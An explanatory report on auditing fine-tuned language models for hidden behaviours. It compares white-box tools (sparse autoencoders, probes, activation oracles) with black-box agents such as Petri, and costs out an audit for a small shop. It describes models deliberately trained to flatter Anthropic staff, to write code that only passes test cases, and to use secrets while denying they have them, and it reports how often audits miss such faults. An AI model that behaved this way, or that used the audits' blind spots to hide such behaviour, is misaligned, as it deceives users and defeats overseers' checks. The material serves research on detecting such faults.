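None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praises only Anthropic researchers. With batched user sampling, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version. When the model had to write a user's message, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

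### Evidence that the agent did not use

Before running the full agent, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool in two ways that took less compute. They gave its output to a language model and asked for ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and they counted how many individual outputs pointed towards that behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap", and they examined three causes.

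The agent never used single-prompt text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. With the single-prompt version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the batched version reliably exposed. When the agent could prefill the start of the target's reply, it often used words the target would probably have written anyway.

Petri, an automated auditing program that turns short scenarios into long test conversations, sometimes distracted the agents. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri raised success on one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but lowered it on a behaviour about animal welfare from 60 runs to 37. Under honesty steering,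 models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

The agent sometimes had useful evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. For the model that writes code only for the test cases, the autoencoder returned latents such as one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked whether the code worked on other inputs. Petri's summaries, which are black-box evidence, accurately described a model that grows increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

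Haiku 4.5 is not a strong investigator by the standards of late 2026, and a better one would probably use more of the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. They had to revise the autoencoder's filters several times before the agent could use the output.

AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, which is lenient because a real auditor would still have to find out which guess, if any, was true. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the scores don't show how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. All the main results come from narrow fine-tunes of one base model.

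### A fault that nobody planted

The researchers also found a fault in their models that they had not planted. They had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviour other than the planted one. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the target finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from half of the models. The cause was a bug in those models' training data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply.

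Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In a test on the worst-affected model, the share of replies with an invented message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. Many developers could make a similar mistake, and a cheap automated scan of transcripts caught this one without any white-box tool. But the fault was common and plainly visible in the text, so this is not evidence that a scan would catch a rare or subtle one.

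### Secrets that a model keeps

Autoencoders did better in a simpler game. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three kinds of model to use information while denying that they have it. The first gives hints about a secret word. The second follows instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, but won't reveal their contents. The third answers personal questions as if it knows the user's gender. The word and gender models are built on Gemma 2 9B, and the instruction model on Llama 3.3 70B.

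A small language model acts as the auditor. It is told what kind of secret to look for, reads one exchange with the target model, and guesses. It gets one guess for the word or the gender and five for the hidden instruction. Some auditors also receive a list of latents from a released autoencoder (Gemma Scope for the Gemma models, Goodfire's for Llama).

Cywiński and colleagues rank the latents with a formula borrowed from text search:

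score = (average activation at the chosen tokens) × log(1 / d)

where d is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the latent is active. Suppose a latent for polite English has an average activation of 40 and is active on 20% of ordinary tokens. With natural logarithms, its score is 40 × 1.61 = 64. A latent for jewellery has an activation of only 10 but is active on one token in 10,000, so its score is 10 × 9.21 = 92 and it ranks higher. Latents that are active everywhere drop down the list.

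The choice of token also matters. The researchers read activations at words such as "my" and "I" in the user's message for the gender model, and at the markers that open the assistant's turn for the word model. An auditor who did not know what kind of secret to expect would have had much more trouble choosing these tokens.

On ordinary prompts, the auditor usually guessed better with the latents than with the exchange alone. Latents from the model before fine-tuning did not help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which Llama can already partly decode. The useful information therefore came from what the model learned in fine-tuning. The autoencoders were trained on the original models, and the fine-tuning used LoRA, so the experiment is also some evidence that a released autoencoder can still be useful after LoRA.

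Lists of related words helped more than written descriptions of latents. When the secret is a single word such as "gold", a description such as "precious materials" may be too broad to identify it. The small auditors also had trouble with more than about 50 descriptions at once, so Cywiński and colleagues split the work into stages.

Black-box methods clearly worked best when the auditor asked for the secret directly. Prefilling the target's reply, or having it write the user's next message, let the auditor find the secret more than 90% of the time on the gender and instruction models. Autoencoders and the logit lens also helped on those two models, but less. A model can refuse a question without recalling the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret then. Almost no method worked on the word model when the auditor asked directly.

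An earlier draft of the same study reported much better white-box results on the word model. Cywiński and colleagues had trained that draft's model on the secret alone, and its activations were biased towards the secret even on unrelated text. For the published version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations as relevant ones, and the white-box advantage shrank. They acknowledge that a capable investigator might find these secrets just by talking to the models for longer.

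### Known concepts and unknown ones

While these games were under way, other researchers were questioning whether autoencoders were useful at all. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the training examples did not cover. They compared autoencoders with linear probes, which are about the simplest classifiers that can read a model's activations. A probe calculates

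score = w · x + b

where x is the activation, and w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples. For Gemma 2 9B, that is 3,584 numbers in w and one in b. Probes did better than autoencoders, and they were cheap. The team cited this and similar work when it cut back its basic research on autoencoders.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on Gemma 2 9B. They built 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained one classifier on the model's activations and another on the autoencoder's latents. The classifier trained on latents did not perform better overall, even when examples were scarce, labels were wrong or one answer was much rarer than the other. Autoencoders at first seemed better at finding misleading correlations and poor data, but simple methods gave similar results.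 In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers report that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

These results don't settle whether autoencoders help an auditor, because an auditor has to know what to look for before using a probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend autoencoders on this basis in *Position*. They argue that the failures all involve concepts the researcher chose in advance, such as basketball players or harmful intent, and that autoencoders are more useful when the researcher can't name the concept beforehand and wants a list of candidates.

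Peng and colleagues also explain why autoencoders should do worse than other methods on known concepts. A rebuilt activation contains no more information than the original, so a classifier that reads the original has an advantage. Written instructions are hard to beat for steering because developers train language models to follow them. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which both prompting and fine-tuning steered a model towards a chosen concept better than an autoencoder did.

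Their main success story is a study of news headlines by Movva and colleagues, who wanted to know which concepts make people click. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest attract more clicks. These hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from methods such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

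Unreliable labels need not spoil the result here. Once the researcher suspects that protest matters, they can mark every headline about protest without using the latent and check the clicks, so an error in the latent wastes some effort. In a filter for harmful prompts, the same error would let a harmful prompt through.

Peng and colleagues list auditing among the uses they recommend for autoencoders. Autoencoders helped little in AuditBench, which is a fair test of that recommendation because the agent does not know what the behaviour is. One possible reason they didn't help more is that an auditor has no data marking which of a model's replies are bad, whereas the headline study could use click counts to pick a few latents from thousands. The closest substitute for such data is a comparison with the base model, but AuditBench's autoencoder tool analysed only the fine-tuned model.

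Peng and colleagues give examples of this kind of comparison that don't require access to the audited model's activations. Tjuatja and Neubig, and separately Jiang and colleagues, used autoencoders to describe texts written by different models, then looked for the descriptions that best distinguished the models. A developer could do the same with replies from the base and fine-tuned models. Movva and colleagues applied a similar method to human preference data, in which people choose between two answers. They found that people often preferred toxic answers, which a developer would want to know before training on such data.

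Peng and colleagues don't claim that the distinction between known and unknown concepts explains everything. They accept that autoencoders may yet become competitive on known concepts, and that some researchers consider problems involving known concepts more important. A small developer may face both kinds of problem. A developer who already worries that a chatbot gives medical advice should write test questions or train a probe. An autoencoder makes more sense for one who has no particular concern and wants to find out what to worry about.

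### Behaviour found in ordinary use

All the auditing games so far plant a behaviour by fine-tuning. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on odd behaviour that open models already had. Their method, CHIVE, starts with real users' conversations from a public collection and samples 30 replies to each prompt. A language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in various ways, samples new replies, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

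In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 replies contained this kind of mistake. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The original names had caused the mistake, because "max" suggests an upper limit.

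Each investigation produces claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded those in between. The false claims are plausible too, because the agent had thought them worth testing.

To evaluate a tool, they gave a second agent the transcript and one claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some agents could also consult an autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder up to five times. The measure is AUROC, the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For Gemma 3 27B, with 1,294 claims, the results were:

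| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools also failed to help on Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of consultations and the number of tokens each covered, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool, but none of this produced a gain. The team had good reason to hope for a different result, since some of its members had helped invent both activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders.

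The agents did take the tools' output into account. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The agent was judging a claim that adding a reminder that chatbots reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can and can't generate text, so the agent lowered its estimate that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25. This was the right direction, because the reminder made no difference.

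In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that setting removed the behaviour completely. But the descriptions suggested that Gemma was drawing on information about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent concluded that changing the setting would make no difference and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

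Overall, the tools made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Weighted by the number of claims of each kind, its accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. A language model that checked the descriptions found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding the frequency of these clues to the prediction made from the transcript raised its AUROC by 0.001, so the clues mostly repeated what the agent could already read in the transcript.

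### Why planted behaviour is easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that auditing games differ because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that stand out, since nothing in the conversation accounts for them. In the secret-word game, an investigator can list the concepts active just before the model replies and pick out any that the conversation never mentioned. In the randomNum example, everything relevant is already in the prompt, so no concept stands out. The investigator needs to know which part of the prompt caused the mistake, and a list of active concepts doesn't show that.

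A small developer may face both kinds of problem. A chatbot that has learned to favour one supplier may resemble the models in the games. One that gives wrong refund dates whenever a customer writes dates in the American style has a fault like those in CHIVE, and editing the prompt is likely to explain it sooner. An investigation of that kind cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1.90 with Claude Opus 4.6, excluding the cost of running the target model. They found that a cheaper investigator could succeed for less than a tenth of the price.

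This prompt editing is also the test's main weakness, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result without a tool to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues treat the task as a proxy for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. A tool that fails on questions with known answers deserves less trust on these. But the researchers filtered out vague or unstable cases, so the proxy covers only behaviour with a clear cause in the prompt and may not represent the harder cases well.

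The agents could read activations but not change them. An agent that could suppress a latent and watch the result would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The restriction was necessary for a fair test, but an investigator in a real audit could intervene, and steering is one of the main uses of a sparse autoencoder. Nobody knows the highest possible score either, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

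### Whether the tools supply new ideas

Defenders of these tools often say they are most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which people can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples from the original work on natural-language autoencoders, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that switched languages because of faulty training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked ten times for five hypotheses.

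In every combination of model and behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the language fault, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the published cause first in nine attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in three. The older models could not have memorised the answers, because their training data predates the publication. The test covered only four cases, though, and the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the wording may have made the guesses easier.

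Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can usually find a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses, so choosing between explanations would be the harder task. Their argument applies to behaviour someone has already noticed. They accept that a tool could still be valuable for scanning many transcripts or suggesting what a fine-tuned model might be hiding. Both uses are closer to what a developer wants from an audit, and Peng and colleagues defend autoencoders for these uses.

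The researchers also tried training models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, as a cheap alternative to reading activations. After training on tens of thousands of claims, Qwen3-8B predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. But Llama 3.1 8B did just as well when trained on the same claims about Qwen. Qwen therefore seems to have learned general facts about its behaviour from the examples, with no evident advantage from predicting itself.

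All three tools in CHIVE describe activations, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding the cause of a behaviour may require access to the model's weights or circuits. Attribution graphs might connect a feature of the prompt to the behaviour, but the study did not test them.

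## What an audit asks of a developer without interpretability staff

Suppose an online shop has used LoRA to fine-tune the chat version of Gemma 3 12B on 20,000 old support conversations. Before customers start using the model, the shop wants to know what else the model learned. The engineer who fine-tuned it will also audit it. This engineer writes Python every day but has never used a sparse autoencoder. The engineer's time costs the shop $100 an hour, and renting an H100 with 80 GB of memory costs $3 an hour.

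The shop and the fault in its model are fictional, and the staff hours are rough estimates. The memory and GPU figures follow from the sizes of the real model and autoencoders, assuming the H100 runs at a sixth of its peak speed.

### Finding something to test

Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and activations of 3,840 numbers. McDougall and colleagues covered four of its layers most densely: 12, 24, 31 and 41. Google DeepMind's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model card, for a smaller Gemma, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents. An autoencoder with 262,144 latents has 2 × 262,144 × 3,840, or 2.0 billion, weights, which take 8 GB at four bytes each. Four of them take 32 GB, and the language model takes another 24 GB at two bytes per weight. The total of 56 GB fits on the H100, but a second copy of the language model would fill the card. The engineer needs only one copy because the shop used LoRA,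 and switching off the LoRA weights restores the base model.

A wide dictionary is much less useful without labels. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B-IT* page opens on a set of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 and lets visitors search their labels. Before choosing a dictionary of 262,144 latents, the engineer should check whether labels exist at that width, or plan to have a language model label the latents that turn up in the audit.

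After loading the autoencoders in SAELens, the engineer checks their fit on both versions of the model, using 200,000 tokens of general text and 200,000 tokens of support conversations. Each version needs one ordinary run and one run with each autoencoder inserted, for a total of ten runs. At 24 billion operations per token, the runs together take about ten minutes. If the fit is poor, refitting the autoencoders costs roughly $10 in GPU time and takes perhaps two days of work.

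Next, the engineer chooses the text on which to compare the two versions, say a million tokens of general text and 4,000 support conversations of 500 tokens each that the fine-tuning did not use. The rest of the audit can only examine latents that this text activates. If a fault appears with one customer in 5,000, there is a 45% chance that none of the 4,000 conversations triggers it. The engineer should therefore add situations that support staff rarely see, such as legal threats, injuries caused by a product and questions about competitors. Someone also has to remove customers' personal details.

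Running both versions on the 3 million tokens and encoding the activations takes about 20 minutes. This gives two activation rates for each of about a million latents, and the engineer has to decide how to rank the changes. A latent that goes from 2.0% of tokens to 2.5% has a larger difference than one that goes from 0.001% to 0.02%, but the second has become 20 times as common. Ranking by difference favours broad changes in style, while ranking by ratio favours rare concepts and noise. A reasonable compromise is to take the top 25 latents by each measure at each layer, 200 in all, and repeat the count on fresh text. *Automating LLM Auditing with Developmental Interpretability* proposes ranking latents by how far they move during fine-tuning, but this requires refitted autoencoders.

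If 150 latents change both times, reading their labels and example passages takes seven and a half hours at three minutes each. Most will represent things the model was fine-tuned to handle, such as order numbers, apologies and delivery times.

For one latent of an older Gemma autoencoder, Neuronpedia draws its example passages from 24,576 web texts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent active once in a million tokens would have about three examples there, probably none of them from a support chat. The engineer should therefore also read the passages in the shop's own conversations where the latent was active.

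### Testing it

Suppose a latent labeled "expiring offers and deadlines" has become more active in replies about returns. The engineer suspects the model invents time limits to hurry customers, perhaps because some of the old conversations were sales chats.

The label is only a hypothesis. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate a label as weakly supported if its only evidence is selected passages that activate the latent. Support is stronger if the latent stays inactive on hard negatives, which resemble the concept but lack it. Here, these could be passages with a date but no deadline, or urgent-sounding passages with no time limit. If the latent is active on every date, the engineer has misunderstood the change.

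A developer can also check a deadline latent against a second dictionary. At these four layers, McDougall and colleagues released additional autoencoders with different random starting values, for one combination of width and L0. A latent that appears in both dictionaries is less likely to be an accident of training, though Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence alone doesn't prove the label right.

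The engineer next uses ordinary prompting to check that the behaviour occurs before trying to explain it. They write 200 questions about returns, none of which mentions a date, and collect one reply to each from both versions of the model. Suppose the base model invents a deadline in 4 replies (2%) and the fine-tuned model in 22 (11%). The gap is nearly four standard errors.

Steering tests whether the latent contributes to the behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that leaves the autoencoder's error in place. For a single latent, it is

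h′ = h + (z′ − z)d

where h is the activation, d is the latent's direction, z is its current strength and z′ is its new one. If the latent has a strength of 12 in the fine-tuned model and 3 in the base model on the same text, the engineer adds −9d. Replacing h with an edited reconstruction would also remove everything the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If the deadlines then disappeared, the engineer couldn't tell which of the two changes was responsible.

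The edit also needs two controls. Setting z′ equal to z should change nothing, so any change points to a programming mistake. An edit of the same length along an unrelated direction shows how much any edit of that size affects the replies. If the number of replies with deadlines falls from 22 to 6 with the real edit but only to 21 with the unrelated one, the latent probably matters. Goodfire found that autoencoders that were narrower and sparser than usual worked better for steering, so a smaller dictionary is worth trying if the edit has no effect.

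Even a successful edit may not reveal how the model normally produces the behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which the edited direction combines a part that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output with a part that can affect the output but is normally inactive. The edit uses the first part to activate the second, which changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

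The shop can act without settling this point. The engineer can search the 20,000 conversations for invented deadlines, remove them, fine-tune the model again, and repeat the 200 questions.

### The bill

| Step | GPU time | Staff hours | What the engineer has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose layers and width | None | 2 | Whether usable labels exist |
| Load the model and autoencoders | Minutes | 4 | Whether odd output means a wrong layer or site |
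| Check the fit | 10 minutes | 6 | Whether the autoencoders need refitting |
| Choose the text | None | 6 | Which rare situations to include |
| Count and rank latents, twice | 40 minutes | 4 | How to weigh rare latents against common ones |
| Read labels and passages | None | 8 | Which labels to believe |
| Form a hypothesis | None | 4 | Which of many small changes could harm a customer |
| Test by prompting | 3 minutes | 6 | What counts as an invented deadline |
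| Test by steering | 6 minutes | 10 | Whether the controls rule out other explanations |
| Decide and write up | None | 6 | Whether to retrain, delay or release |

The computation takes about an hour and costs about $3. In practice, the shop will rent the GPU for the roughly 30 hours the engineer spends writing and debugging code, which costs about $90. The 56 staff hours cost $5,600. The next version of the model should be much cheaper to audit because the text, code and test questions will already exist.

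Steering takes the longest and is the easiest step to leave out. A developer that plans to fix the training data anyway can justify the fix with the 200 questions alone.

### The same audit without a released suite

If the shop instead fine-tuned a model of the same size for which nobody has released autoencoders, the engineer could train some on the residual stream at four layers and three sparsity levels, with 65,536 latents each. The training data could be activations from 500 million tokens, half from each version of the model.

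Each of these 12 autoencoders has 0.5 billion weights and takes 8 GB during training, at 16 bytes per weight. Six of them and the language model take 72 GB, which just fits in memory, so the engineer has to train them in two groups and run the model over the text twice. The two runs take 40 hours and the training takes 30, and together they cost $210. Allowing for one failed attempt doubles that to $420. Labelling one set of 262,144 latents costs about $60 with a cheap language model.

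Staff time is a bigger problem. Learning to train autoencoders, tuning them, checking their quality and setting up labelling might add 70 hours, but the engineer no longer needs the six-hour fit check, so the total rises from 56 hours to 120.

Tuning a sparse autoencoder is difficult because nobody knows how many features a real model has. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 latents active at a time, but only 23.4% with 50. An engineer working on a real model could not calculate this score, and so might not notice a bad setting. Automatic tuning may help a little. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a set of autoencoders for the residual stream of a small Gemma 4 model, uses a controller instead of manual tuning at each layer.

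A team in this position should probably not start by training autoencoders. Average activation differences need none and take seconds to calculate.

### A black-box audit of the same model

The shop could also have a language model do most of the questioning. Petri, the open-source auditing program, uses three models. An auditor model plays an invented customer and talks with the shop's model, and a judge model scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* page lists more than 170 built-in scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions, and says that running every scenario takes "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend".

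That spend can be estimated from the prices for Claude Opus 4.7 in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which are, per million tokens, $5 for input, $25 for output, $6.25 for saving text in a cache and $0.50 for reading it back. Suppose a conversation has 30 turns, each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, and the auditor writes 700 tokens per turn, including its reasoning.

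| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's writing | 21,000 | $0.53 |
| Rereading the conversation at every turn | 465,000 | $0.23 |
| Saving new text in the cache | 30,000 | $0.19 |
| The judge's reading | 30,000 | $0.15 |
| The judge's writing | 5,000 | $0.13 |

At about $1.22 per conversation, running all 170 scenarios would cost roughly $210 for each version of the model. Many would be of little use to a shop, because Sheshadri and colleagues note that the default scenarios in the version of Petri they used mostly give the model chances to commit high-stakes sabotage. The engineer would do better to write 50 scenarios with the support staff. Each is a short instruction, such as "The customer wants to return a kettle but has lost the receipt. See whether the assistant puts pressure on them." Running each scenario twice on both versions of the model would take 200 conversations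 and cost about $244.

Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* guide identifies a weak auditor model as the most common cause of disappointing audits. It also recommends auditing the base model, because differences between two runs are more informative than absolute scores. The judge also scores whether the auditor failed or got stuck in a loop, and the engineer should discard or repeat those conversations. Petri leaves prefilling off by default because many providers restrict it, but the shop runs its own model and can turn it on. This may be worthwhile, since batches of prefilled replies were among the best tools in AuditBench.

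The developer also has its training data, which an agent can read. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it 20 times on each of eight malicious and five harmless fine-tunes. The agent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.849 when it had only the training data, and 0.563, barely better than guessing, when it could only question the models.

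With all the main tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious fine-tunes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That figure is fragile because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a single audit can determine where the 1% threshold falls. When the agent could not run code, its detection rate fell to 4.2%. The attackers had also disguised their data so that each example looked harmless, whereas harmful data left by accident in a shop's old conversations would not be disguised.

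At the same prices, each run of such an agent costs about $2.25 if it writes 25,000 tokens over 40 turns and rereads an average of 50,000 tokens per turn. Ten runs cost about $23.

| | Released suite | No suite | Black-box audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 56 | 120 | 26 |
| Staff cost | $5,600 | $12,000 | $2,600 |
| GPU rental | $90 | $510 | $30 |
| Language-model fees | About $1 | $60 | $267 |
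| Total | About $5,700 | About $12,600 | About $2,900 |

The 26 hours consist of three for setting up, five for writing scenarios, six for reading the transcripts with the worst scores, six for follow-up questions, and six for the decision and report. The last two tasks are also part of the audit with autoencoders and need to be done only once, so both audits together take about 70 hours instead of 82.

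The hours are the least reliable numbers in this comparison. An engineer who gets stuck on activation code could easily take twice the hours in the first column, whereas the black-box audit mostly requires skills the developer already has.

### What makes the work easier

Much of the free material is good. Google DeepMind provides two notebooks that run in a browser, one for using the Gemma autoencoders and one for training JumpReLU autoencoders. It also says that ARENA, a course for aspiring alignment researchers, will switch its exercises to Gemma Scope 2. Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope 2 demo focuses on safety-related latents in the 27B chat model, and McDougall and colleagues recommend that beginners start with the older Gemma Scope demo.

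For ordinary testing, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has over 200 ready-made evaluations, which would show whether fine-tuning has damaged the model's general abilities. Petri is built on Inspect, and its documentation has a version for language models, so a coding agent can read it and set up the first run.

Coding agents could also shorten the autoencoder audit. Loading, checking the fit, counting latents and steering take 24 of the 56 hours, and most of that is programming. If an agent halved that time, the shop would save $1,200. The other 32 hours are spent choosing text, reading, questioning the model and making decisions. An agent can help with these, but the engineer still has to judge the result.

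Paid services promise to do more of this work. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico, a research platform with an agent that plans and runs experiments. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an introduction to an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives the price as $1,000 per seat per month. Projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost over a million dollars. For the shop, a month of Silico costs as much as ten hours of its engineer's time, so the subscription could pay for itself in one audit if the results are reliable.

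Goodfire claims on its *Understand and debug your AI model* page that one of its methods cost about 90 times less per intervention than using a language model as a judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks. But an intervention usually starts from a fault that is already known. A customer who wants to find unknown faults should ask how Goodfire's Silico performs on models with faults that the company did not plant. The AuditBench models are public, so an outside group could run that test.

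### What stays hard

Better software doesn't make labels more accurate. Heap and colleagues, cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, found that autoencoders for trained language models and autoencoders for models with random weights had similar average interpretability scores in several settings. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a latent represents something the model learned. One description can also fit several unrelated latents. For the shop, "customer complaints" might describe a latent for angry customers, one for faulty goods and one for the model's own apologies.

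A null result is even harder to interpret. A latent may be inactive because a narrower latent has taken its place, and switching one off may have no effect because the model has another route to the same answer. The publisher may also have removed the relevant latents. Goodfire deleted about 30% of the latents in its autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of those in its autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B because it considered them harmful. An auditor looking for dangerous tendencies in the 8B model might find nothing because the latents were deleted.

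Suppose one in ten fine-tuned models like the shop's has a hidden fault, and an audit finds such a fault a third of the time, roughly the rate for the AuditBench agent that could only chat. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a fault, and the audit finds 33 of them. If it raises no false alarms, 967 models pass, and 67 of those still have a fault. A model that passes therefore has about a 7% chance of having a hidden fault, compared with 10% before the audit.

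Ordinary prompting has the same weakness, but it is easier to measure. If none of the 200 replies contains an invented deadline, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, with 95% confidence. For a shop that answers 10,000 questions about returns each month, that would be up to 150 replies with an invented deadline.

A developer can estimate its detection rate by running a small auditing game. A colleague secretly fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on training data that includes a few hundred conversations showing a mild fault, then asks the engineer to find the fault. If the engineer fails, a clean result on the real model is weak evidence that it has no similar faults. One success doesn't show that the method is reliable, but three or four trials would teach the engineer more about it than a tutorial would.

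Acting on a finding takes judgement too. Suppressing the deadline latent in the live product might stop the invented deadlines, but it could also stop the model from mentioning the real return deadline. A latent may also not be the best way to steer. In CLaS-Bench, which tests methods for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while a version based on autoencoder latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. Cleaning the training data avoids the need to steer, but the shop then has to repeat its ordinary product tests on the new model.

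### Who runs these audits

There is little public evidence that small developers use these tools to audit their fine-tuned models. Model cards that report an internal audit of a fine-tuned open model are hard to find, and there appears to be no survey of how many teams have tried one. The tools' download counts can't show this, because they include students doing course exercises as well as companies checking products.

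The closest examples fall short of a complete audit. Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* describes plans to use a one-layer autoencoder to compare the base model with fine-tuned versions, but lists the comparison as ongoing research. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* page describes a talk that uses the Japanese company Rakuten as an example. Rakuten's application detects personal data in several languages, a target the company could specify in advance.

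Black-box auditing has a better record of use, though mostly at large organisations. Anthropic used automated auditors for its Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 system cards, and the UK AI Security Institute tested Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Petri. Small companies rarely publish their internal tests, so some may be auditing their models without saying so. But if many were, there would probably be more tutorials, complaints and bug reports from their engineers.

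### Where the barrier lies

Some people regard the released suites as the decisive step. At rental prices, the compute for the first Gemma Scope would have cost at least $100,000, which no shop would spend on checking a chatbot. In the budget above, the release saves the engineer 64 hours, even compared with making a much smaller set in-house. It also gives everyone the same numbered latents, so when one user finds a wrong label, all the others can benefit, which can't happen with a private dictionary. Supporters can reasonably expect agents to take over much of the remaining work, since an agent built for one public suite can serve thousands of developers.

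The budget also supports the opposite view, that expertise is the barrier. With a released suite, GPU rental is less than 2% of the cost of the audit. The engineer can download everything and still reach a false conclusion without seeing an error message. Sheshadri and colleagues could tune their tools because they knew which behaviours they had planted. The shop doesn't know which behaviours its models have, so its engineer could audit ten models and never learn which judgements were wrong. The best counterargument is that the small auditing game gives the engineer some feedback, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

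A third group recommends that small teams start with black-box tests. The shop's audit with autoencoders ended with 200 ordinary questions, and the answers to those questions justified retraining. An agent reading the training data might have suggested the same questions for a few dollars. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs to keep it independent of any AI company, which may make its results more credible to customers. Black-box tests also work on models with no suite, and a support manager can read the transcripts and decide whether a reply is acceptable.

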